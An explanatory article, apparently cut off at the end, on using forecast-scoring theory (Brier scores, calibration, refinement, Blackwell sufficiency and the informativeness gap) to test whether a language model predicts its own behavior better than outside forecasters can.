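# Comparing Calibrated Forecasters with Different Information: How to Tell Whether an AI Model Knows More About Its Own Behavior Than Outsiders Do

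## What is compared when a model predicts its own behavior?

A language model is a computer program that receives a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a self-prediction test, researchers describe a prompt to the model, ask how it would respond, and compare the answer with what the model does when it receives that prompt. A correct answer may come from information about itself that only the model has, or from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which another model or an experienced user could apply just as well. To find out which, researchers need to compare the model's predictions with those of a second forecaster. Much of the theory for comparing forecasters comes from meteorology, and it applies to language models with few changes.

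The question matters in practice because behavioral evaluations, in which developers put a model in a situation and record what it does, cover only a small part of the settings a deployed model may meet (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026, *Strangers to Themselves*). Long tasks that involve tools and several parties are especially expensive to build and measure. Asking the model what it would do is much cheaper. But Blandfort and Pawar add that earlier studies of whether models' statements match their behavior lacked a baseline that predicts the behavior without consulting the model. A match could therefore reflect generic knowledge, in which case a developer could ask another model just as well.

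Philosophers call people's special relation to their own mental states "privileged access." *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: a person knows they are hungry without watching their own behavior or consulting outside evidence. Whether language models have anything comparable is an open research question. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list such access among the field's core hypotheses. They judge that it is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

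### Asking about a prompt, then running it

The most widely used form of the test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025). In one conversation, the researchers ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given a certain prompt, such as one asking for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. In a separate conversation, they give the model the prompt itself. If it answers "Togo", the correct self-prediction was "o". Other questions ask whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

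The researchers ask the model for a property of its answer rather than the answer itself. A model that had to reproduce its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording, respond to the prompt as usual, and score perfectly without predicting anything. Binder and colleagues also do not let the model reason in writing before it replies, because they hypothesize that basic introspective abilities do not depend on such reasoning.

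Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might correctly answer a question about its own behavior through self-simulation. Before producing a word, the model internally computes the response it would give, then computes the relevant property of that response. This would be a real but modest ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes modeling one's own outputs from introspection proper. According to the paper, a model may predict itself well because it can use its own learned abstractions, and this does not demonstrate any explicit awareness of how it processes text.

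Many tests run the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring next token, so each self-prediction is either right or wrong. Even then, the percentage of correct predictions is not very informative on its own. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time, a forecaster who always answers "even" is right 80 percent of the time without looking at the prompts. At higher temperatures, the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose the model is asked to name an animal and answers "cat" in 60 percent of runs, "bear" in 30 percent and "bat" in 10 percent. The second letter is then "a" in 70 percent of runs, so the ideal self-prediction is a probability of 0.7 for "a", and scoring such a prediction is more complicated than counting correct answers.

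### Outcomes, forecasts and scores

An outcome is a yes-or-no event, coded 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. For example, it is 1 if the model complies with a request and 0 if it refuses. A forecast is a probability for that event, such as 0.7, stated beforehand. A self-forecast is one made by the model whose behavior is being predicted. An outside forecaster is anyone or anything else that predicts the same behavior, such as another model, a trained classifier, a person, or a plain statistic like the 80 percent above.

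Calibration is the most familiar test of such forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Likewise, if a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to complying with each of 100 requests, it should comply with about 30 of them. Dawid also notes that a forecaster can pass this test by stating the long-run frequency of rain every day, even though this doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

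Some of the self-prediction literature uses "calibration" more strictly. Binder and colleagues run the model repeatedly on each prompt, estimate how often it gives each answer, and check how closely the predicted probabilities match those frequencies. A forecaster who always gave the average frequency across prompts would fail that check. Here we use "calibration" in Dawid's sense.

Rewarding a forecaster for telling cases apart requires a score. The oldest in common use is the Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In the version now usual for a single event, it is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Brier's example uses ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts score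 0.095, while forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would score 0.21. Brier's published figures are twice as large, 0.19 and 0.42, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.

Brier worried about forecasters who might "hedge", stating something other than what they believed in order to improve their marks. A score that gives them no reason to do so is called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a strictly proper score as one on which a forecaster's best expected result comes from stating their true belief, and from nothing else. The Brier score qualifies. If the event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

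q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. When q is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a cautious 0.5, and 0.30 for an overconfident 1. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not proper, although it looks just as sensible. It gives the honest 0.7 an average penalty of 0.42 and the overconfident 1 only 0.30. A self-prediction study that used such a measure would favor whichever forecaster exaggerated more.

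Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are comparable only when they refer to the same set of cases, because some cases are harder to predict than others. The self-forecast and the outside forecast must therefore cover the same prompts and the same model.

### A running example

Suppose a model refuses some of the requests it receives. A request has feature T if the user gives a professional reason for asking, which anyone can see in the text. It has feature U if training happened to leave this model inclined to help with the request's subject. A reader can see the subject in the text, but can't tell from the text whether the model is inclined to help with it. All four combinations of having or lacking T and U are equally common, and the figures are invented.

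| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Probability that the model complies | Forecast from T alone | Forecast from U alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and U | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T only | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| U only | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The outside forecaster reads the prompt and knows how often the model has complied in the past with and without a professional reason. That is the public information. Among prompts with T, half have a compliance probability of 0.9 and half 0.5, so the outsider says 0.7. For prompts without T, the same reasoning gives 0.3. The self-forecast responds to U alone and, by the same arithmetic, is also 0.7 or 0.3. (A real model reads the whole prompt and could use T as well. The example leaves T out of the self-forecast to keep the two pieces of information apart.)

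Both forecasters are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Yet they disagree on half of the prompts, where one forecasts 0.7 and the other 0.3, so their equal scores do not show that they have equal knowledge. To see the difference, we need to look at refinement, which is how well a calibrated forecaster separates events that will happen from those that will not, and at whether the two forecasts together predict better than either does alone.

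In this example, U is privileged information. The outsider can only predict a 0.7 chance of acceptance, while U separates the prompts the model accepts 90% of the time from those it accepts half the time. But U is privileged only relative to this outsider. Someone who had recorded the model's past refusals by subject could learn which subjects it accepts more often, so U would be public to them.

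### Missing information and missing computation

An outsider can know less than the model for two reasons. It may lack information it needs to work out U, however long it calculates. Or it may have all the information that determines U but not have done the calculation. People use "privileged" for the model's advantage in both cases, but the difference is important for language models because an outsider can, in principle, have all the information.

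A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, its weights, and a procedure for applying them to a text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists five things that determine the output of a single call: the weights, the text the model receives, the rule for choosing tokens, the state of the random number generator and the program's numerical environment. If all five are fixed, the output is the same every time, and if only the random state is left open, the output is a draw from a fixed distribution. An outsider with the weights, the prompt and enough computing power could therefore work out that distribution. In the running example, this outsider would forecast 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the case, and the model's self-forecast would add no information.

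The numerical environment slightly complicates the comparison. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that, even at temperature 0, one prompt can yield different outputs depending on whether the computer processes it alone or in a batch with others. Batching can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects the last digits because computers round as they add. This can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. But neither outsiders nor a model answering a hypothetical question has information about the future batch, so this gives the model no advantage.

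No model, therefore, has privileged information relative to every conceivable outsider. A claim of privilege has to specify a weaker outsider, including what that outsider sees and how much it can compute. The limit on computation is easy to forget because Shannon's theory, the standard mathematical account of information, ignores it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decipher them, even though they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

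Xu and colleagues fix this by making the definition depend on the observer. Let V be the set of prediction methods an observer can use. The usable information in some evidence is how much that evidence lowers the average logarithmic loss (another proper score) of the best method in V. If V contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's quantity again. If V is limited, calculation can create usable information, as when someone deciphers the messages and hands over the plain text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a related point about simulation. An observer without limits can run a process forward to see what it does, whereas a limited one has to rely on whatever patterns it can learn.

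A self-forecast can be like the deciphered message. The model computes it from its weights and the prompt, so an outsider who has both would learn nothing from it if they had unlimited computing power, but may learn a lot if they have too little to do the calculation themselves.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) says that a model introspects when it gains information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could carry out with equal or less computation. The paper compares introspection under a weaker definition to the case of a sleeper whose temperature is taken by an experimenter. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is about the sleeper's own body, but anyone in the room could have made it by reading the thermometer.

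The amount of work a prediction takes matters a good deal in self-prediction, because the obvious alternative to asking a model what it would do is running it. At temperature 0, one run is enough to find out. At higher temperatures, one run gives a single draw, and an outsider would need about 100 to estimate a compliance probability with a standard error of 0.05. A model that could state that probability in a single reply would save most of this work, even for an outsider who lacked no information. Developers also cannot easily run the model in the long, complicated situations that worry them most.

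Experiments differ in the outsider they choose. Binder and colleagues use a second model that is trained on records of the first model's behavior but cannot run the first model on the test prompt. They acknowledge that if the second model fails to predict a fact about the first, that fact might still be derivable from the records. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use simple classifiers that see only an early representation of the input. They require that a model's report depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. This has to mean that a certain kind of classifier cannot recover the answer from the input, because the input determines a fixed model's internal states, apart from rounding, and no report could meet the requirement literally. If the classifier does as well as the model, the test has shown no privileged access. If it does worse, the model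 has an advantage over that classifier, but a larger classifier might still match the model.

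## When does one calibrated forecaster know more than another?

When a model and an outsider forecast the same behavior, calibration alone doesn't show which one knows more, because both can be calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on odd days and 0 percent on even days, while another gives 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

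### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, must know that frequency, but calibration doesn't require even that. As Foster and Hart recount, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. The forecaster records how often it has rained after each number it announced, and looks for a number that matches this record, such as 40 percent if it rained on 40 percent of the days when it said 40. If no number matches, it chooses randomly between neighboring numbers so that the errors cancel on average. This method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, so an outsider who learned after each prompt whether a model had complied could become calibrated about the model's refusals without reading any prompts.

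In a finite sample, a forecaster who knows less can look better calibrated than one who knows more. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between each stated probability and the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider n cases whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. A forecaster who states these true probabilities never repeats a number, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1. With 100 cases, the measured error averages about 0.33. If a forecaster says 0.5 every time, that number is compared with the frequency across all 100 cases, and the error averages about 0.03.

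Grouping similar forecasts together only reduces the problem. Lu and colleagues show that using a squared version of the error removes it. With this version, a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by stating the true probabilities, and a more informative calibrated forecaster never has a larger expected error than a less informative one.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and knowledge, and a short calculation separates the two. Sort the cases into bins, so that all cases with the same forecast p are in one bin. Let w(p) be the share of all cases in that bin, and o(p) the share of the bin's cases in which the event happens. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, with o(p) in place of q, the average squared error in the bin is

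(p − o(p))² + o(p)(1 − o(p)).

Averaging over the bins gives

Brier score = Σ w(p)(p − o(p))² + Σ w(p) o(p)(1 − o(p)).

Foster and Hart call the first sum the calibration score. It is zero when every stated probability equals the observed frequency. The other sum is the refinement score, which is the average variance of the outcomes within a bin. It is low when each bin contains cases that turn out alike, whatever number the forecaster attached to the bin. (The wording is awkward: a low refinement score means a highly refined forecaster.)

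In the alternating-rain example, a forecaster who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days is badly calibrated, with a calibration score of 0.0625. But the refinement score is 0, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry days perfectly. The forecaster's Brier score of 0.0625 is still much better than the 0.25 of the calibrated forecaster who says 50 percent every day.

For a calibrated forecaster, o(p) equals p, and the Brier score is the average of p(1 − p). If μ is the base rate, this average equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of the forecasts. So when two calibrated forecasters predict the same cases, the one whose forecasts vary more has the better Brier score. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes this from the side of a listener, who gains little by asking a calibrated expert whose answer can be guessed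 beforehand.

Someone else can also correct a forecaster's calibration. Suppose it rained on only 40 percent of the days on which a forecaster said 70 percent. Anyone who knows this can replace each 70 with 40. Correcting every forecast value this way removes the calibration score and leaves the refinement score unchanged. Foster and Hart prove that an observer can do nearly as well in real time, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on previous occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. They call this "calibeating," because the observer beats the forecaster's Brier score by about the amount of the calibration score. With k possible forecasts and t cases, the observer's Brier score exceeds the forecaster's refinement score by at most k(ln t + 1)/t. For eleven possible forecasts (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on) and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 0.011.

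The observer uses only the sorting into bins, so the forecasts need not be numbers. If a model is asked whether it would comply, answers of "likely" or "unlikely" could be as informative as percentages. Poor calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. An outsider with a record of the model's self-forecasts and its later behavior could correct the numbers, but could not improve the sorting without information of their own.

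The refinement score is informative only if each bin contains enough cases. If every forecast is a different number, each bin holds one case, and the score is 0 no matter how little the forecaster knows. Self-forecasts read off a model's token probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so researchers have to group them into ranges, which makes the split of the total score into calibration and refinement approximate. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that the error is small if the forecasts in each bin are close together and the total score does not change abruptly with the forecast. It also shows that when all forecasts in a bin are identical, every proper score splits exactly into these two parts, as DeGroot and Fienberg found in the 1980s for yes-or-no events.

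### Refinement and sufficiency

Two calibrated forecasters may rank differently under different proper scores, because each score has its own refinement part. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, looked for a comparison that does not depend on the score. They consider forecaster A at least as good as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding random noise.

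Let a(x) be the frequency with which A states the probability x, and b(y) the frequency with which B states y. The noise is a rule h(y | x), which gives the probability of announcing y after hearing x. For each x, these probabilities add up to 1. Calibrated forecaster A is "at least as refined" as calibrated forecaster B if some such rule satisfies two equations for every y:

Σₓ h(y | x) a(x) = b(y)

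Σₓ h(y | x) x a(x) = y b(y)

The first equation means that the imitation announces each number as often as B does. The second means that the imitation is calibrated, meaning that the event happens in a fraction y of the cases in which it announces y.

For example, suppose A says 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, and B says 0.7 or 0.3 equally often. We can use A's forecasts to imitate B by announcing 0.7 after a random three quarters of A's 0.9s and a random quarter of A's 0.1s, and 0.3 otherwise. The event then happens in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 of the cases in which we announce 0.7, so that forecast is calibrated. We cannot use B's forecasts to imitate A, because adding noise to forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 cannot produce a calibrated forecast of 0.9.

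DeGroot stresses that the imitation shares only the statistical properties of B's forecasts and does not reproduce B's forecast on a given day. For example, the imitation may be 0.7 when B's forecast is 0.3.

Sufficiency extends the idea to forecasters who may be miscalibrated. Instead of one frequency for each forecast, take two: a(x | 1) is the frequency of x among cases in which the event happens, and a(x | 0) is its frequency among cases in which it does not. A is sufficient for B if a single noise rule turns A's forecasts into B's in both kinds of case:

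Σₓ h(y | x) a(x | θ) = b(y | θ), for θ = 0 and θ = 1.

The rule has to be the same for both values of θ because whoever adds the noise does not know the outcome. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that, for calibrated forecasters, A is sufficient for B exactly when A is at least as refined as B.

The definition comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who in the early 1950s studied when one experiment is more informative than another. For Blackwell, an experiment is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Here the state is whether the event will happen, and the observation is the forecast. Blackwell's theorem is that you can add noise to one experiment to imitate another if and only if every decision-maker, whatever their goals, would do at least as well with the first as with the second.

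If adding noise to A's forecasts can imitate B's, then having A's forecasts cannot be worse, because someone who has them could always add the noise and act as though they had B's. The main part of the theorem is the converse, that if A's forecasts are universally preferred, then such a noise rule exists.

The most refined calibrated forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right, while the least refined always states the base rate, which anyone can do by ignoring the forecasts they hear. Refinement is only a partial order, so for some pairs in between, neither forecaster is at least as refined as the other.

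### Testing for the order

Searching for a noise rule directly is inconvenient. For yes-or-no events there are several equivalent conditions, which DeGroot and Fienberg collect from their own and earlier work. For calibrated forecasters A and B on the same cases, A is at least as refined as B if and only if any one of the following holds:

- Every decision-maker does at least as well on average with A's forecasts as with B's.
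- A has at least as good an average score as B under every proper score.
- A's forecasts are a spread of B's: it is possible to match the two sets of forecasts so that each of B's forecasts equals the average of the A forecasts matched with it.
- S(t) is at least as large for A as for B at every t between 0 and 1.

Let F(u) be the share of forecasts that are at most u, and let S(t) be the area under F from 0 to t. S(t) equals the average of max(t − p, 0) over the forecasts p.

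Suppose a developer can inspect a model's response before anyone else sees it. Inspecting costs t, and catching a harmful response is worth 1. If a calibrated forecast gives a probability p that the response is harmful, the developer should inspect when p is greater than t, for an average gain of p − t. Over all cases, the developer's average gain is the average of max(p − t, 0), which equals S(t) + μ − t. Since μ and t are the same for both forecasters, the developer does better with whichever forecaster has the larger S(t).

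More complicated decisions reduce to this one. For any fixed action, the expected payoff is a straight line in p. A decision-maker picks the best action for each p, so their expected payoff is the highest of several straight lines, which is a convex curve. Any such curve is a straight line plus a positively weighted sum of functions max(p − t, 0), for different values of t. The straight line adds the same amount to both forecasters' average payoffs, because calibrated forecasts for the same cases have the same average, μ. So if S is at least as large for A at every t, A is at least as good for every decision.

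Proper scores work the same way, since a calibrated forecaster's average score is also the average of a convex curve, apart from its sign. For the Brier score, the curve is p². This score weights all values of t equally, so the difference between two calibrated forecasters' scores is twice the area between their S curves.

Statisticians often plot a quantity closely related to S, the average loss at each decision threshold. This plot is called a Murphy diagram, and the area under its curve is the Brier score. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere scores better under every proper scoring rule (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023)).

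When two forecasters each state the correct probability given what they know, and one has all the other's information and more, the better-informed forecaster has the better expected result under every strictly proper score, according to a proof by Holzmann and Eulert cited in *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019). A model may not have this advantage over an outsider, even though it reads the same prompt and also has its own internal states. The outsider may have records of the model's past behavior that the model has never seen, so that neither one's information contains the other's. The model may also make poor use of what it has. In either case, we can only tell which forecaster is better by scoring their forecasts.

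The test on S(t) works only for yes-or-no events. Many self-prediction tests involve predicting something with more than two possible outcomes, such as the second character of an answer. DeGroot and Fienberg extend the definition of refinement to these cases, and the condition on convex functions also carries over, but they could not find a simple test like the one on S(t). They mention linear programming as a way to look for a noise rule. A researcher can also split the question into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the character will be a vowel. A forecaster who is at least as refined on the full question is at least as refined on each of these, but DeGroot and Fienberg had no proof of the converse.

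### Two forecasters without a ranking

Suppose the event happens half the time. Forecaster A says 0.2 or 0.8, equally often. Forecaster B says 0 in a quarter of cases, 0.5 in half and 1 in the remaining quarter. Both are calibrated. A always has a moderately good idea of what will happen, while B is certain half the time and has no idea otherwise.

If each forecaster must answer yes or no, A is right 80 percent of the time and B 75 percent, because B is always right when it is certain and right half the time otherwise. But B has the better Brier score. A's expected score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on every case, while B's is 0 when it is certain and 0.25 when it is not, an average of 0.125.

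The values of S explain the disagreement:

| t | S(t) for A | S(t) for B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | equal |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.125 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | equal |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |

A is more useful for decisions with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, and B is more useful for all others. When inspection costs 0.5, the developer in the example above gains 0.15 per case with A's forecasts and 0.125 with B's. When it costs 0.2, the developer gains 0.30 with A's and 0.35 with B's. Accuracy depends only on the threshold of 0.5, where A's advantage over B is largest. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, and B is more useful at most of them.

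Two strictly proper scores can also disagree about which forecaster is better, so the problem is not just that accuracy is a crude measure. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* uses almost the same pair, except that B is certain in only two fifths of cases. B still has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16 in the version used here, but A does slightly better under the spherical score, with a penalty of 0.1754 against 0.1757. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the scores disagree only about which one is more refined.

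*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), which introduced Murphy diagrams, also ranks neither forecaster above the other when their curves cross. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that this is the correct conclusion rather than a defect of the method. For example, which of two sets of medical forecasts is better can depend on how likely an illness must be before a doctor intervenes.

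A model may therefore predict itself better than an outsider does on one score but not on another. If a study reports only accuracy, a model that is certain how it will behave on a few kinds of prompt could appear to know less than an outsider with a vague idea about every kind. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the forecasts or plotting the curves.

### How large is the advantage?

Blackwell's order does not rank forecasters whose curves cross, and when it does rank two forecasters, it does not measure how much they differ. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) proposes a measure that works in both cases, called the informativeness gap. The gap of A over B is the largest amount by which a decision-maker could do better with A's forecasts than with B's. To keep this amount finite, the paper considers only decisions in which whether the event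 happens changes the payoff of any given action by at most 1. The gap of B over A is defined separately. If both forecasters are calibrated, the gap of A over B is zero exactly when B is at least as refined as A.

For calibrated forecasters, Feng and colleagues prove that the gap of A over B is twice the largest value of S_A(t) − S_B(t). The factor of two appears because the decision with the largest advantage is whether to bet for or against the event, and the forecast can help with either bet. In the example, S_A exceeds S_B by at most 0.025, at t = 0.5, so the gap of A over B is 0.05. S_B exceeds S_A by at most 0.05, at t = 0.2 and t = 0.8, so the gap of B over A is 0.10.

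They also derive the gap by matching forecasts, which connects it to the idea of a spread. They match each of A's forecasts with some of B's so that the average of those B forecasts is as close as possible to A's. The gap of A over B is the average distance that remains. In the example, A's 0.2 goes with all of B's 0s and half of its 0.5s, which average 0.25, and A's 0.8 goes with the rest, which average 0.75. Each average is 0.05 from A's forecast, so the gap is again 0.05. If B's forecasts were a spread of A's, the averages could equal A's forecasts exactly and the gap would be zero.

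The informativeness gap also applies to miscalibrated forecasters, assuming the decision-maker treats their forecasts as the true probabilities. Let o(p) be the actual frequency of the event when the forecast is p. We correct S(t) for miscalibration by adding the average of p − o(p) over all cases, counting cases with forecasts above t as zero. The gap is twice the largest difference between the corrected curves.

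Miscalibration sometimes does little harm. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a forecaster correctly says 0 or 100 percent in 99 percent of cases. In the rest, it says 49 percent when the true frequency is 51 percent, or 51 percent when it is 49 percent. It is still at least as useful for every decision as a calibrated forecaster that always says 50 percent.

In other cases, miscalibration makes a knowledgeable forecaster worse than useless. Suppose a forecaster says 51 percent whenever the event is certain not to happen, and 49 percent whenever it is certain to happen. Someone who bets at even odds on the side the forecast favors loses every time. A constant forecast of 50 percent has a gap of about 0.51 over this forecaster, even though anyone who knew its habit could predict the event perfectly from its forecasts. The gap measures how useful forecasts are when taken at face value,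 so a researcher who wants to compare knowledge should recalibrate both forecasters first.

Feng and colleagues tried their measure on four language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models forecast the weather and the price of Bitcoin, not their own behavior. Comparing all six pairs of models on ten kinds of event gave 60 comparisons. The smaller of the two models' gaps over each other was rarely exactly zero, but it was at most about 0.05 in more than 80 percent of the comparisons and at most 0.1 in nearly all of them. So in practice, one model was usually at least about as useful as the other for every decision.

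Some of the small gaps may be due to chance. An estimated gap is the largest of many noisy differences, so it tends to be above zero even when two forecasters are equally good. Feng and colleagues show that estimating the gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, or at least several hundred for ε = 0.05. Their Bitcoin data cover about 400 days.

They examine two comparisons in detail, one in which the standard measures disagree and one in which they are almost tied.

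| Event | Model | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Gap over the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on a single day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 |
| Rain on a single day | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 |
| Bitcoin rises by $100 | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 |
| Bitcoin rises by $100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 |

Gemini has the larger gap in both cases. For rain, Gemini's advantage is greatest at a threshold of 0.65, while Qwen is more useful at low thresholds. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gap can help a company choose a forecaster when other measures do not.

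That is a reasonable use, but the figures are weaker evidence of which model knows more. Both Bitcoin scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 0.5. For rain, the calibration part of the Brier score is at least the square of the expected calibration error. That square is 0.133 for Gemini and 0.128 for Qwen. If the measured frequencies are reliable, more than half of each model's Brier score comes from miscalibration, which an observer with past records could correct. The figures do not show which model would score better after that correction.

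Not every recalibration method helps, either. Feng and colleagues applied six common methods, fitting each on 45 percent of the data and testing it on the rest. Temperature scaling, which makes all forecasts more or less extreme by a single factor, did worst. In nearly half of the cases, the original forecasts had a gap of more than 0.05 over the rescaled ones. For histogram binning, which replaces all forecasts in a range with one number, this happened in roughly 30 percent of cases.

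Temperature scaling can make the stated probabilities worse, but it preserves the forecaster's distinctions between cases because it never gives two different forecasts the same value. Histogram binning can also erase some of those distinctions. Researchers who recalibrate self-forecasts before comparing them with an outsider's should therefore check that the method hasn't removed some of the knowledge they are testing for.

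### What the forecast distributions leave out

Refinement, the S curves and the informativeness gap all depend on how often each forecaster states each number and how often the event then happens, not on whether the two forecasters give the same forecast for the same case. In the running example of a model that refuses some requests, the outsider and the self-forecast therefore count as equally refined, even though they use different features of the prompt.

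DeGroot's example is more extreme. Two experts each give an event a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. They both say 3/4 in 9/16 of cases, both say 1/4 in 1/16, and disagree in the remaining 6/16. The event happens exactly when they agree. Each expert is calibrated. When one says 3/4, for instance, the other agrees three quarters of the time, so the event happens three quarters of the time. Their forecasts have the same distribution, so comparing one expert with the other would show no difference. But someone who hears both knows for certain whether the event will happen.

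A forecaster who is strictly less refined than another can still add information. DeGroot and Fienberg show that A can be sufficient for B without being sufficient for A and B together. A is sufficient for both together only if, once A's forecast is known, B's forecast makes no difference to the frequency of the event. Checking this requires a record of both forecasts on the same cases. An outsider who outscores a model may therefore still learn something from the model's self-forecasts.

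Without records of the outcomes, it may be impossible to combine two forecasts. *Refinement as a Service* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two advertising platforms predict whether users will click on an ad, and there are four equally common types of user. One platform predicts a 0.3 chance for types 1 and 2 and 0.7 for types 3 and 4. The other predicts 0.4 for types 1 and 3 and 0.6 for types 2 and 4. The true rates for the four types could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 would also fit both platforms' forecasts. So although the platforms have different information, neither can improve its forecasts by learning the other's without outcome records.

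Tang and Zhang also distinguish a forecaster's signal, which is whatever the forecaster has noticed about the case, from the number attached to it. Because two different signals can lead to the same number, they say that one forecaster refines another if the first's signal is enough to simulate the second's.

The difference between a forecast and the signal behind it can matter when the outsider has information of their own. Suppose a model notices one of two signals in a prompt, A or B, and each makes compliance 50 percent likely, so the model forecasts 0.5 in both cases. The outsider knows whether the user gave a professional reason. After signal A, the model complies exactly when the user gave a reason, and after signal B, exactly when the user did not. If users give a reason half the time, independently of the signal, the forecast adds nothing to what the outsider knows, but the signal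 would let the outsider predict the model's behavior perfectly. A model's internal states can therefore contain information the outsider lacks even when its self-forecast looks uninformative.

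## Does the model's forecast add anything to the outsider's?

Researchers can measure what the model's forecast adds by giving it to the outsider and seeing how much the outsider's predictions improve. Comparing the two forecasters' scores is not enough, because the model's forecast can be less accurate than the outsider's and still contain information the outsider lacks.

### One outsider and three models

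In the running example, the outsider knows only whether the user gives a professional reason (feature T). It forecasts 0.7 or 0.3 accordingly and has a Brier score of 0.21. We can compare this outsider with three models that comply at the same rates but use different features to forecast their own behavior.

Suppose the self-forecast depends on feature U, the model's trained inclination to help with the subject. This forecast is also either 0.7 or 0.3, so the model also scores 0.21. Someone who hears both forecasts can tell all four kinds of prompt apart and can forecast 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.1. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), so the expected scores are 0.09, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, an average of 0.17.

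Now suppose the self-forecast depends on T instead. The model again scores 0.21, the same as the outsider. But its forecast always matches the outsider's, so someone who has both forecasts still scores 0.21.

Finally, suppose the model has a vague impression of U that is right 75 percent of the time. When it has the impression that U is present, the chance of compliance is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Otherwise it is 0.4. The model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is worse than the outsider. Together, the two forecasts give these probabilities:

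| Professional reason? | Model's impression | Probability of compliance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | U | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Yes | Not U | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.24 |
| No | U | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.24 |
| No | Not U | 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.16 |

The average is 0.20, so the self-forecast improves the outsider's score by 0.01.

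| What the self-forecast uses | Self-forecast's score | Outsider's score | Both together | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
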